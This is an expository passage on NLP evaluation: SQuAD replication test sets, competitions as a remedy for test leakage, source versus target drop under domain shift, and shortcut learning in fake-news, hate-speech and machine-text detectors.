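The researchers built four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. One used other Wikipedia articles from the list that SQuAD's creators had drawn on, as they stood around the time of SQuAD's release. The others used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched passage lengths to SQuAD's and hired online workers to write the questions and answers, keeping the original instructions, worker requirements, time limits and pay (adjusted for inflation). Any remaining difference between the four sets should come from the source text.

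SQuAD's organisers required entrants to upload working programs, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them as submitted. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 training examples. The changes below are relative to the original SQuAD.

| New test text | Average change for models (F1) | Change for people (F1) | Slope of fitted line |
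|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.5 | −2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 |

The first row tests for adaptive overfitting, and the models pass. Their scores on the new Wikipedia questions, plotted against their scores on the old test set, lie close to a straight line. The slope of 0.92 means that the strongest models lost a little more than the weaker ones, as they would if they had fitted the old test set. But human scores also fell by 2.7 points, as much as the top model's, and the people had not been tuned to SQuAD. Slightly noisier questions or answers in the new set are a more likely explanation.

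The method can also detect models that were trained on the answers. Miller and colleagues plotted scores on SQuAD's public development questions against scores on its hidden test questions. Nearly all the models lay on one line, even though developers had used the development questions heavily to choose between versions. Three models had development scores that were too high for that line, and their developers turned out to have trained them on the development questions.

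The other three rows show how much scores fell when the text changed. The drop was small for newspaper articles and large for Reddit posts and product reviews. XLNet, the top model on SQuAD, matched the human average of 95.1 there, but on the Amazon questions it scored 81.7 and people scored 92.1. People had already dropped to 92.4 on the new Wikipedia questions, so they scored only about 0.3 points lower on reviews than on Wikipedia. With about 1,000 questions per set, a difference that small could easily be chance.

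Miller and colleagues also checked whether a different mix of questions could explain the drops. They split SQuAD's questions by type of answer, measured each model's F1 on each type, and calculated what it would score if the types were as common as in the new sets. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of two to three points, but the actual loss was 14.0. Similar checks on the questions' grammar and the reasoning they required also explained little of the drop.

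### What a slope above 1 implies

The slope of 1.36 for Amazon means that a model that scores 10 points higher than another on SQuAD tends to score 13.6 points higher on the reviews. Better models therefore lose fewer points when the text changes. AllenNLP BiDAF, an older model, fell by 21.0 points, from 77.2 to 56.2, while BERT-Large fell by 11.9, from 92.7 to 80.8. This is the study's strongest evidence in defense of competitions, because entrants competed only on Wikipedia passages and the winning systems were also much better at answering questions about reviews of kitchen appliances.

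However, a slope above 1 doesn't show that later models had become especially good at coping with new text. The slope is steep partly because a model that already scores 90 on SQuAD has much less room to improve there than on the reviews. If a new technique removed a third of the errors on both, a model scoring 85 on SQuAD and 70 on the reviews would rise to 90 and 80. It would gain twice as many points on the reviews, even though its errors fell by the same proportion on both.

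Progress was slower on the Amazon reviews when measured by the share of errors removed. Going from AllenNLP BiDAF to BERT-Large removes 68% of the shortfall from a perfect score on SQuAD and 56% on Amazon. Miller and colleagues found something similar when they replotted the scores on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100. The slopes for the four test sets ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 on this scale, and a straight line fit the Amazon data better. So the gap was narrowing in points, but it is much less clear that the models were becoming more robust.

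### Competitions as a gold standard for generative AI

Generative AI has brought a different threat to benchmarks. Developers train large language models on much of the public web, so the training data may include the test questions and their answers. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue that this leakage is now the most important problem in evaluation and that competitions handle it best. They wrote the paper while working at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the argument deserves attention.

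Sculley and colleagues accept the results above and write that they were deeply surprised by how little harm overfitting had done. But they argue that held-out items from the training distribution are the wrong test for generative AI, because people want to know whether a model can handle problems unlike those it was trained on. A fixed public benchmark can't test this for long. Every major language model they tried had learned the contents of standard Kaggle test sets in detail. They propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network, even if this makes results harder to reproduce.

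Three features help competitions measure real progress. First, all teams attempt a new task during the same period, so the task is equally new to everyone and the results are directly comparable. Second, organisers can keep the test items hidden by running the submitted models on a server with no network access. Third, they can score models on data that did not exist when the contest closed. In a 2023 contest, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet characterised, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize, for fixing software faults, freezes the submitted models for three months and tests them on faults that users report during that time.

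Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that contests have had data leaks too. In one, entrants had to find artificial alien signals that the organisers had added to real radio-telescope recordings. The organisers had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings, and the tiny difference revealed the answer. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competitors find such flaws quickly. This is plausible for flaws that raise a team's score, since teams have good reason to look for them. They have much less reason to look for differences between the contest data and the text people will use the system on.

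Fresh, secret questions make the comparison between entrants fair, but they aren't necessarily typical of any particular use. If organisers choose problems because they are unlike the training data, the score doesn't estimate accuracy on a company's emails or a hospital's notes. Sculley and colleagues list the connection between contest results and real-world performance as a subject for future study. They offer one encouraging case, a contest on predicting how quickly mRNA vaccines break down. Competitors improved on the best existing method by 25% in four weeks, and the organisers found that the solutions also worked on much longer RNA sequences than those in the contest. This tested the solutions outside the contest's own data, but it is only one case, and RNA sequences are very different from newspaper articles and tweets.

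### Tuning to a test set and tuning to a source

The SQuAD results put a rough limit on how much of the drop in scores test-set reuse can explain. The average model lost 1.5 points on new Wikipedia questions and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The 1.5 points include any overfitting, along with the effect of small differences in how the two Wikipedia sets were made. Even if all 1.5 points were due to overfitting, more than nine tenths of the loss on Amazon reviews would come from the change of text. Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar view from the exceptions in their study, some of which had large gaps between public and private scores because the two sets contained different kinds of items. They suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

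A private test set cannot show whether a system depends on the source the test text came from. A private set of Wall Street Journal sentences would most likely have confirmed the small gain from Gildea's word-pair counts, even though those counts did not help on the Brown Corpus.

The SQuAD slopes suggest that most improvements on that benchmark were more useful, since they also raised scores on Reddit and Amazon. But neither an entrant nor a company choosing a system to answer questions about its products could have known this from the leaderboard without labelled questions about reviews. Contest organisers can supply such a test by including hidden items from a second source, as the organisers of CoNLL-2005 did.

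## The case that the new text is simply harder

A model that scores lower on new text may transfer poorly, or the new text may be harder. Calderon and colleagues raised this problem in a study first posted in May 2023. Researchers usually measured robustness by comparing a model's score on new text with its score on text like its training data. If the new text is difficult even for models trained on it, that comparison makes a model look less portable than it is.

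### Source drop and target drop

Let $A_{s,t}$ be the score of a model trained on domain $s$ and tested on domain $t$. Two reference points are available for judging that score. One is the same model's score on its source domain, and the other is the score of a model of the same kind trained on the target domain:

$$\text{source drop} = A_{s,s} - A_{s,t}, \qquad \text{target drop} = A_{t,t} - A_{s,t}.$$

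Subtracting the second from the first removes $A_{s,t}$, which leaves

$$\text{source drop} = \text{target drop} + (A_{s,s} - A_{t,t}).$$

The term in brackets is the in-domain difference. It compares two models, each tested on the kind of text it was trained on, so it is positive when the target domain is harder even for a model trained on it.

Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C.

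| Target | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The model trained on source text drops 15 points on both B and C. On B, a developer could gain five points by training on text from B. On C, the source-trained model already scores higher than the model trained on C's own text, so the whole drop can be attributed to C being a harder domain.

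### What the signs of the two drops mean

Either drop can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. The scores in this table are invented.

| Source drop | Target drop | Source model at home | Source model on target | Target-trained model on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 90 | 75 | 80 |
| Positive | Negative | 90 | 75 | 70 |
| Negative | Positive | 75 | 80 | 90 |
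| Negative | Negative | 70 | 80 | 75 |

In the first row, the model scores lower than it did on its matched test set and lower than a model trained on the new text would, so both measures indicate a transfer problem. In the second row, its score falls, but no model trained on the new text does better. In the fourth row, neither measure shows a problem.

The third row is the easiest to miss in practice. The model's score rises from 75 to 80 on the new text, so a developer who looks only for a fall would conclude that it transfers well. But the new text is easy, and a model trained on it would score 90. Pradhan and colleagues found something close to this case when they tested role labellers. Their Brown-trained labeller scored only 1.8 points lower at naming roles on the Journal than on Brown, but a Journal-trained labeller scored 7.8 points higher than it did on the Journal.

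A negative target drop means that a model does better on the target domain when trained on source text than when trained on target text. This can happen because the source domain has far more labelled examples, or more consistent ones. The second row can therefore describe a target domain with a poor training set as well as one with difficult text.

### How much harder the Brown Corpus is

Gildea found that a parser trained on the Wall Street Journal lost accuracy on the Brown Corpus. The experiment included a parser trained on Brown, so it provides all three scores. McClosky and colleagues also give all three scores for the Roark and Charniak parsers.

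| Parser | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gildea's | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Roark | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Charniak | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

By this calculation, about two fifths of each parser's fall came from Brown being harder, and the rest from training on the wrong text. The results for the three parsers are close, but all three comparisons are weakened by a difference in training set size. The Journal parsers had about 40,000 labelled sentences, while the analysed part of Brown has about 25,000, of which roughly 20,000 were used for training. A parser trained on twice as much Brown text would probably have scored higher on Brown, which would raise the target drop and shrink the in-domain difference by the same amount. The 2.4 points are therefore better read as an upper limit on how much harder Brown was for Gildea's parser.

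The share of the loss attributed to difficulty also depends on the reference model. Training the Roark parser on Brown and the Journal together, with more weight on Brown, raised its score on Brown from 84.7 to 85.6. If that parser is the reference for what a parser can achieve with local labels, the target drop is 4.5 points instead of 3.6, and only 1.4 points are left to attribute to harder text.

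This choice can even change the sign of a small target drop. On development data from Brown, a Journal parser that had also trained on its own analyses of 2.5 million unlabelled news sentences scored 87.7 with a reranker. The Brown-trained parser scored 87.4 with the same reranker, so the target drop was −0.3. When McClosky and colleagues also trained the Brown parser on 250,000 of the machine-analysed news sentences, it scored 88.1, and the target drop became +0.4. Both differences are small, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that the Brown labels had no value.

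Even when the target drop is near zero, the two models can behave differently. The self-trained Journal parser and the fully Brown-trained one produced identical trees for only 45% of sentences. Of 2,049 development sentences, the Brown parser did better on 580 and the Journal parser on 486, and they tied on the rest. The Brown parser was more likely to do better on general fiction, adventure stories, romances, mysteries and memoirs, while the Journal parser was more likely to do better on sentences with more prepositions. Someone parsing only romances would have had more reason to prefer the Brown parser than the overall average suggests.

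### The study of 14,000 shifts

Few datasets allow this calculation, because every domain needs labelled text for both training and testing. Calderon and colleagues assembled a benchmark of seven language tasks that met this condition. They measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 models. Some of the models were fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the others were large language models given a few worked examples in the prompt.

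Both kinds of model lost accuracy when the domain changed, so Calderon and colleagues do not dismiss the problem. But a move to a harder domain could often explain a large source drop. They therefore recommend reporting the target drop alongside the source drop. This is sound advice even if difficulty usually plays a small part, because the source drop alone cannot show whether it does in a given case.

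The fine-tuned models did best on matched test sets, but the few-shot models often scored higher on text from another domain. This would be expected if fine-tuning fits a model closely to the source of its training data. A few examples in a prompt change a model much less than thousands of training examples do, so their domain matters less.

A model with a smaller drop can still score lower on the target. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 90 on its source test set and 80 on the target, while a few-shot model scores 76 and 74. The few-shot model drops by only 6 points, compared with 10, but the fine-tuned model is still the better choice for the target. The finding that few-shot models often scored higher across domains is therefore more useful than a finding that they lost less. The study, last revised in April 2024 and published that November, describes the models of that period.

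Yuan, Chen and colleagues made nearly the opposite complaint at a conference in December 2023. They found that the shifts used in earlier robustness studies were commonly not challenging enough, and they built BOSS, a benchmark of 20 datasets covering five tasks, to provide harder ones. The two positions are compatible, since a shift can be too mild to reveal a failure of transfer, and a harsh one can lower the score for other reasons. But a benchmark builder who looks for large source drops will tend to pick difficult datasets as well as unfamiliar ones. Checking the target drop would help separate difficulty from unfamiliarity.

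### Difficulty cancels when every shift runs both ways

The identity also limits how much difficulty can explain. Suppose researchers train a model on each of several domains and test it on all the others. Each domain is then the source as often as it is the target, so the differences between source and target in-domain scores cancel when averaged over all the shifts. The average source drop therefore equals the average target drop.

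The scores for naming roles show this with two domains. Here the training sets were also the same size.

| Shift | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal to Brown | 13.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Brown to Journal | 1.8 | 7.8 | −6.0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Difficulty explains why the move to Brown looked so much worse than the move back, but it doesn't explain the average loss of 7.5 points, which would remain however difficulty was divided between the two corpora. More generally, a harder target can account for an unusually large source drop, but not for a positive average over a balanced set of shifts.

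Much of the older research was not balanced in this way, because researchers trained parsers on the Journal and tested them on fiction, email or speech, and seldom did the reverse. If edited newspaper prose is easier to analyse than most other text, nearly all of those studies had positive in-domain differences, and their source drops overstated the loss from training on the wrong domain. In the history of parsing, the argument is most persuasive for these studies. It supports reducing the losses they reported, though for the parsers above the reduction is less than half of the reported loss.

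### Whether people find the new text harder

Human scores are another check on difficulty. In the SQuAD replication, people lost 3.0 points on questions about Amazon reviews, while the average model lost 17.4. Miller and colleagues conclude that a change in the Bayes error rate, the lowest error any system could achieve, cannot fully explain the models' drop. Even an ideal system would lose points because some questions have no clear answer and some answer keys contain mistakes. But people scored 92.1 on the reviews, so an ideal system could score at least about that high. Even if the best possible score on the original questions was 100, it can have fallen by no more than about 8 points.

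This rules out one meaning of "harder" but not the one Calderon and colleagues had in mind. Their in-domain difference depends on how well a model does after training on the target domain, and even then a domain that is easy for people can be hard for a model. People had also read plenty of product reviews before answering the questions, so the domain was not new to them as it was to the models. The researchers could not compute the target drop because that requires a training set of questions about reviews, and they collected only test sets.

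Miller and colleagues did have some indirect evidence from a 2019 contest that asked entrants to train on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. They tested some of the resulting models on their new questions, and the best, Delphi, outscored every SQuAD-only model on both Reddit and Amazon. All the models answered the same questions, so better training had recovered some of the loss. But many of the other contest models showed little or no gain in robustness, and all of them scored well below people. It is hard to tell from this how large the target drop would have been.

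To check whether the questions themselves were harder, Miller and colleagues also sorted 192 questions from each set by the reasoning they required. Some kinds were more common in the new text. Questions that needed knowledge of the world to connect two different wordings made up 8.3% of the original set, 20.3% of the Reddit set and 18.8% of the Amazon set. But this can't account for much of the drop in scores. Even if a model scored 30 points lower on such questions than on others, an increase of 12 percentage points in their share would lower its overall score by only 3.6 points, and the average loss on Reddit was 14.0. Questions that required combining several sentences made up 16.7% of both the New York Times and Amazon sets, although models lost 3.8 points on the first and 17.4 on the second.

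Counts like these cannot detect differences in difficulty within a category. A question about a review might need the same kind of reasoning as one about an encyclopaedia article and still be harder, because the review rambles or leaves out what the product is. So the checks are evidence that the new text isn't harder in the obvious ways, but it could still be harder in subtler ones.

The seven-rule baseline at CoNLL-2005 scored higher on fiction than on the Journal, which also suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain why the trained systems did worse on fiction.

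### Other ways to divide a drop

Part of the trouble is that "harder" covers several things, and the in-domain difference lumps them together with the size and quality of the target's training set. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a finer split. Their method attributes a drop in performance to three sources:

- an increase in examples that are hard for the model but were common in its training data
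- a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answers
- poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training.

A classifier of opinions that moves from newspapers to reviews might meet more sentences that mix praise and blame, words whose force changes, such as "unpredictable", and slang. Only the mixed sentences are harder in the everyday sense. A developer would also respond to each problem differently, since labelled examples would help with slang but might add little for mixed opinions.

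Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method on census tables and satellite images, not on language. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) presents a related method and suggests applying it to text indirectly, through short numerical summaries of each passage or concepts that people can interpret. It adds that working directly on text needs more research. Unlike a census record, a sentence has no fixed columns, and two domains may share hardly any sentences, so it is hard to decide which examples in the new domain count as familiar.

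### Who can use the target drop

A low score is a problem for someone who needs a working system, whatever the cause. A company whose complaint classifier falls from 90% to 75% accuracy has to deal with two and a half times as many errors, whether or not a locally trained classifier would have done better. If the company planned its staffing on the benchmark score, it underestimated the error rate by the size of the source drop.

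The cause matters when the company decides what to do next. A large target drop means labelled local text would probably help. A small one suggests spending the money on a better model, clearer labelling rules or people to check the output. In tests on Yoruba names by Falola and colleagues, a little local training data helped greatly on radio and hardly at all on films, even though the source drop was larger for films. Judged by the source drop, films would have seemed more worth labelling.

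Those gains are not strict target drops, since the second model was still trained on the news text, with very little from each new source. Measuring a strict target drop takes much more annotation. The test portion of Brown holds about 46,000 words, and at the Penn Treebank's slower rate of 750 words an hour, annotators would need about 60 hours to correct its grammatical analysis. The corrected test portion is enough to measure a Journal parser's source drop. Measuring the target drop also requires the training portion, some 366,000 words, which would take nearly 500 more hours to correct.

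A team that has trained a parser on Brown no longer needs the Journal parser. Teams import a model because they lack labelled target text, so the target drop is mainly useful to researchers who already have several labelled domains to compare. Few-shot prompting is a partial exception because its "training set" is only a handful of examples. Once a team has labelled a test set, it can replace the examples in the prompt with local ones and measure the target drop with almost no extra work.

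## Whether models learn the task or the habits of one corpus

A model can do badly on new text because it learned too little. The role labellers trained on the Journal, for instance, had never seen some of the verbs in the fiction. A model can also score well on one corpus and badly on new text because it learned a shortcut instead of the task. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the first corpus but has no stable connection with the task. Classifiers that detect fake news, hate speech or machine-written text are especially prone to shortcuts because of the way people collect the examples.

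### How a mark of the source becomes a shortcut

Suppose developers want a classifier that separates true news stories from false ones. Checking each story is slow, so they label 1,000 stories from a news agency as true and 1,000 from websites known for inventing stories as false. The agency usually opens its stories with a dateline, which gives the city and the agency's name. Datelines appear in 98% of its stories and 1% of the others.

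1. The developers shuffle the 2,000 stories and set aside 400 for testing, half from each source.
2. Training gives the most weight to the features that best separate the two labels, and the dateline separates them almost perfectly.
3. The test stories come from the same two sources, so about 196 of the 200 agency stories have a dateline and about 198 of the 200 others have none.
4. A classifier that checks only for a dateline gets 394 of the 400 right, and the developers report an accuracy of 98.5%.

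Now suppose they try the classifier on 400 stories from a single newspaper that puts a dateline on 98% of what it prints. Half of the stories are true, and the newspaper has retracted the other half. The classifier labels 196 stories in each half as true, so it gets 200 of the 400 right, no better than guessing.

Giving the classifier some real evidence would not help. Say that stories also contain a weaker clue, such as whether they name their witnesses, and that it points to the right label 80% of the time in both collections. If the two clues are independent within each class, the best way to combine them is to multiply their odds. For a story that has a dateline but names no witnesses, the odds that it is true are

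$$\frac{0.98}{0.01} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 24.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

If a story names its witnesses but has no dateline, the odds are about 12 to 1 that it is false. The best possible classifier for this corpus therefore always follows the dateline, whether or not the story names its witnesses. A classifier that used only the witnesses would be right 80% of the time on both collections, but on the first it would score 18.5 points lower than the one that follows the dateline.

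### The ISOT audit

ISOT, a widely used public corpus of genuine and fake news, has much the same design. It combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Studies routinely report F1 scores above 98 on it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited the corpus to find out what those scores measure. The scores below are for a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word or pair of words.

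| What the classifier had to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| The article's subject heading, with no text | 100.0 |
| Titles and articles, unaltered | 99.4 |
| The same, without duplicates or the agency's name | 98.1 |
| The cleaned text, with only 543 training articles | 93.3 |
| The cleaned text, titles only | 92.7 |
| The cleaned text, without its 1,000 most telling words | 92.6 |

The genuine articles have only two subject headings, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others, so the heading alone is enough to tell them apart. If that field stays in the data, a model can pass the test by matching headings to labels.

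The text had obvious flaws too. Reuters's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. But fixing both problems lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The remaining signal was spread across the whole style of writing. Several of the words that counted most had little to do with whether a story was true. "Said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports, counted towards "genuine", while "video" and "getty", which come from the way websites embed clips and credit pictures, counted towards "fake".

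Verma describes the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much information one variable carries about another. A publisher's style carries far more information about the label in the benchmark than in ordinary use. The dateline in the earlier example carries about 0.89 of a possible 1 bit in the two-source corpus and none in the newspaper. More training data of the same kind cannot fix this, because ISOT has no publisher with both genuine and fake articles. A rule based on style and a rule based on truth would fit it equally well, and the style rule is much easier to learn.

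Verma also tested the models on new topics within ISOT, training them on Reuters politics articles and fake articles under three headings, then testing them on Reuters world news and fake articles under the other three. The best simple model's F1 fell from 99.1 to 80.7. Most of that fall came from label shift, since fake articles made up 46% of the original test set but only 12% of the new one. When Verma resampled the new test set to restore the original balance, F1 was 94.3, about five points below the original score.

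DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, did better than the simple models on the random split, with an F1 of 99.9, but much worse on the new topics, with 25.9. It classified almost every article on those topics as fake. Even at the original balance it scored only 68.9, and four more training runs gave similar results. A better threshold would have recovered much of the loss, but finding one requires labelled articles on the new topics. Developers of such a model would have had no warning, because its F1 on held-out articles from the training topics was 99.95.

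The simple model could have scored 94.3 on new topics without learning anything about truth. Every genuine article in both halves of the test came from Reuters, so the agency's style was as useful a clue on world news as on politics. Splitting the corpus by date also left this shortcut in place, and the models' scores barely fell.

### From ISOT to LIAR

To test on a completely different source, Verma trained three models on all 38,826 ISOT articles left after removing duplicates, then tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. Verma merged PolitiFact's six ratings into two classes, fake and genuine. Calling every statement genuine would be right 56.35% of the time, and all three models did worse. The best simple model was right 52.0% of the time. Given one fake and one genuine statement, the models rated the fake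 one as more likely to be fake only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

But LIAR differs from ISOT in text length and in what its labels mean, as well as in source. Its statements average 18 words, against 415 for ISOT articles, so they give a model much less information. Verma acknowledges that the test changes source and length at once. An ISOT article counts as fake if it came from a flagged outlet, even if every sentence in it is accurate, while a LIAR statement counts as fake if PolitiFact rated it "barely true" or worse. Some of the collapse is therefore concept shift. Verma gives no score for a model trained on LIAR, so the target drop is unknown. Such a model might not do much better, because 18 words rarely contain enough evidence to check a claim.

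This makes the LIAR result a poor estimate of how much an ISOT model would lose on full articles from new publishers. It is better evidence that an F1 of 99 doesn't show an ability to recognise false claims. The evidence that ISOT rewards shortcuts doesn't depend on LIAR, since the subject headings and the most heavily weighted words come from ISOT itself. Verma proposes two cleaner tests, one with full articles from a different corpus and one with genuine and retracted articles from the same publisher.

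### Hate speech and the rules for labelling it

Offensive posts usually make up less than 3% of social media, so researchers who label a random sample find few examples. Most instead search for slurs or collect posts from accounts known for abuse, and the resulting data reflect how they were collected. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies that trained a detector on one such dataset and tested it on another. The studies usually reported macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes and so gives the rarer class equal weight.

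In a 2018 study, two kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points when trained on one Twitter dataset and tested on another. Detectors built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost between 2 and 30 points in a 2019 study of four datasets. In 2020, other researchers found losses of around 30 points for two systems that had been considered the best available. These results describe older systems, and some of the starting scores were too high. The 2020 study found that one leading system's developers had used the test data when extracting features, and the other's had duplicated examples before splitting the data into training and test sets. Both errors raised the systems' original scores.

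Some of the loss came from detectors learning shortcuts. In one widely used Twitter dataset, two users had written 65% of the hateful posts, and their posts were in both the training and the test set. A detector could score well by recognising how those two people wrote. "Football" and "announcer" were also among the words most strongly associated with hate in that dataset, because of the topics its collectors happened to include.

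Differences in definition also lower the scores, but they are a form of concept shift, not a shortcut. The guidelines for that dataset count a racist or sexist slur as grounds for labelling a post hateful. Under another dataset's guidelines, an offensive word isn't enough by itself. A third dataset covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so an attack on a religious group would count as not hateful.

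Developers can check separately whether a detector relies on recognising users and whether two datasets define their labels differently. For the first check, they put all of each user's posts in either the training set or the test set, so the detector gains nothing from recognising a user while the labelling rules stay the same. For the second, annotators relabel a sample of the new dataset under the old guidelines. The definitions then match, so any remaining drop in performance has another cause.

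Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a detector on one English dataset and tested it on another. Its macro-F1 was 79.5 on the first and 43.1 on the second. They attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards. The first dataset emphasises direct insults and profanity, while the second includes a lot of indirect discrimination.

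Differing definitions probably don't explain the whole loss, because training on the second dataset's labels should then have recovered most of it. Ren and colleagues tried several ways of adding those labels, and the scores reached only 51 to 54. Class balance is part of the problem. Only 11.8% of the English posts in the second dataset's test portion count as inoffensive, so labelling every post offensive would give a macro-F1 of about 47, higher than the transferred detector's. Ren and colleagues also had to convert the second dataset's labels, and they counted any post with a label other than "normal" as offensive, including posts labelled "fearful". The definitions clearly differ, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 36 lost points this difference explains.

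Other recent detectors also score unevenly across datasets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, ran four existing detectors on four benchmarks. Cardiff-RoBERTa had an F1 of 90.8 on one set of tweets and 68.8 on a collection called Measuring Hate Speech. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, scored 85.3 on text generated by language models and 55.5 on Measuring Hate Speech. Annotators rated each post in Measuring Hate Speech by severity, so researchers must choose a cut-off for hate, and a different cut-off would change the scores. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports macro-F1 scores for the language model Qwen3-8B of 77.0 within one dataset of implicit hate, and 64.0 and 71.4 on two others.

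Detectors sometimes score lower on new posts because those posts are harder to classify. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech detectors on Bangla. The best one had an F1 of 91.4 on benchmark data and 75.3 on about 200 newly collected posts. It scored 63.4 on hate expressed indirectly, through sarcasm or emojis. With so few posts, each of the lower scores is uncertain by six points or more, but even a detector that used no shortcuts would probably do worse on indirect hate than on plain hate.

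### Two corpora of machine-written text

Datasets for detecting machine-written text also combine sources. Researchers gather human writing from existing collections and generate the machine-written part themselves, so the two classes can differ in format, length and subject as well as authorship.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compared data from two 2025 competitions. The PAN data consists of essays, news and fiction, and much of its human text is older fiction or writing by people deliberately disguising their style. The COLING data draws on Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers and how-to guides, among other sources. The researchers measured 30 features of each text, such as the number of paragraphs and the share of pronouns, and trained four standard classifiers on each dataset. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

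| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

The classifiers trained on PAN lost 19 to 30 points when tested on COLING, with XGBoost falling furthest. Those trained on COLING lost almost nothing on PAN, and logistic regression gained seven points. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Classifiers may learn something more general from COLING because it is more varied, or COLING may be a harder test, which would lower scores whatever the training data.

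The target drop supports the second explanation more than the first. On COLING, the PAN-trained support vector machine scored only 0.2 points below the COLING-trained one. On PAN, however, the COLING-trained classifiers scored 13 to 19 points below the PAN-trained ones, so transfer in that direction reduced performance far more than the stable scores suggest.

The classifiers' errors make even the 0.2-point difference less reassuring. On 10,000 COLING texts, the best COLING-trained classifier wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 written by people, or 74%. Its F1 was still about 81, because 63% of the texts were machine-written and it flagged nearly all of those. A rule that flagged every text would have scored 77 on that sample and about 78 on PAN. Most of the scores in the last three columns are close to those values, and some are below them. The COLING-trained classifiers lost little on PAN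 largely because their COLING scores were already close to what flagging every text would achieve.

The classifiers also relied on different features. Those trained on PAN depended most on the variety of parts of speech, and those trained on COLING on the number of paragraphs and on how well a text compresses. The COLING texts that the best classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly, had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for the human texts it correctly passed. Pudasaini and colleagues call the paragraph count a formatting artefact. A classifier that relies on it would be more likely to flag a short comment that someone wrote without a line break.

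The four PAN-trained classifiers did better when combined, with an average F1 of 94.6 on Ghostbuster, a third collection. The classifier with the best PAN score had reached only 64.0 there by itself. Flagging every text as machine-written would have scored about 80 if two thirds of the texts were machine-written, as in the collection as a whole. So the PAN data did contain some evidence of machine authorship that carried over, although the best classifier on PAN could not use it reliably.

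### Formal essays that detectors flag

A detector can also transfer to text from new language models and still have learned the wrong thing. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested detectors on formal essays by students who were native English speakers. One publicly available detector, chatgpt-detector-roberta, flagged 56% of the essays as machine-written, at a threshold set to flag only 1% of a less formal sample of human text.

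The share of human writing that a detector flags depends heavily on its threshold. Smirnov trained another detector on top of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, and measured how much formal human writing it flagged at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Formal human writing flagged |
|---|---|
| The detector's default | 70% |
| 1% false alarms on the reference human text | 40% |
| Catches 90% of machine text from a familiar domain | 5.5% |
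| Catches 90% of text from unfamiliar language models | 69% |

A developer could report a false-alarm rate of 5.5% or 70% for the same detector on the same essays. The 5.5% figure applies when the machine-written text is of a kind the detector was trained on. Catching text from new models requires a much looser threshold, which raises the false-alarm rate again.

Smirnov argues that detectors mostly respond to how predictable a text is to a language model. Both machine-written text and polished, formal prose tend to be predictable. The pretrained model already represents this property before it is trained as a detector. A simple classifier on top of the unmodified model achieved 76% of the full detector's above-chance ability to recognise text from unfamiliar generators.

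Experiments support this account. When Smirnov compared human and machine texts that the detector internally represented as equally predictable, its score for ranking unfamiliar machine text above human text fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. On familiar news text, the score stayed at 0.99. The detector had evidently learned other differences between human and machine text in its training data, which were of little use on unfamiliar text. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers also raised the detector's estimate that a machine had written them, by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

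Predictability works across many language models, so it also works when tested on new ones. In this it differs from a Reuters dateline, which is a habit of one corpus. But it fails on a particular group of human writers, and a benchmark with few formal essays would not reveal this, even if its machine-written text came from dozens of sources.

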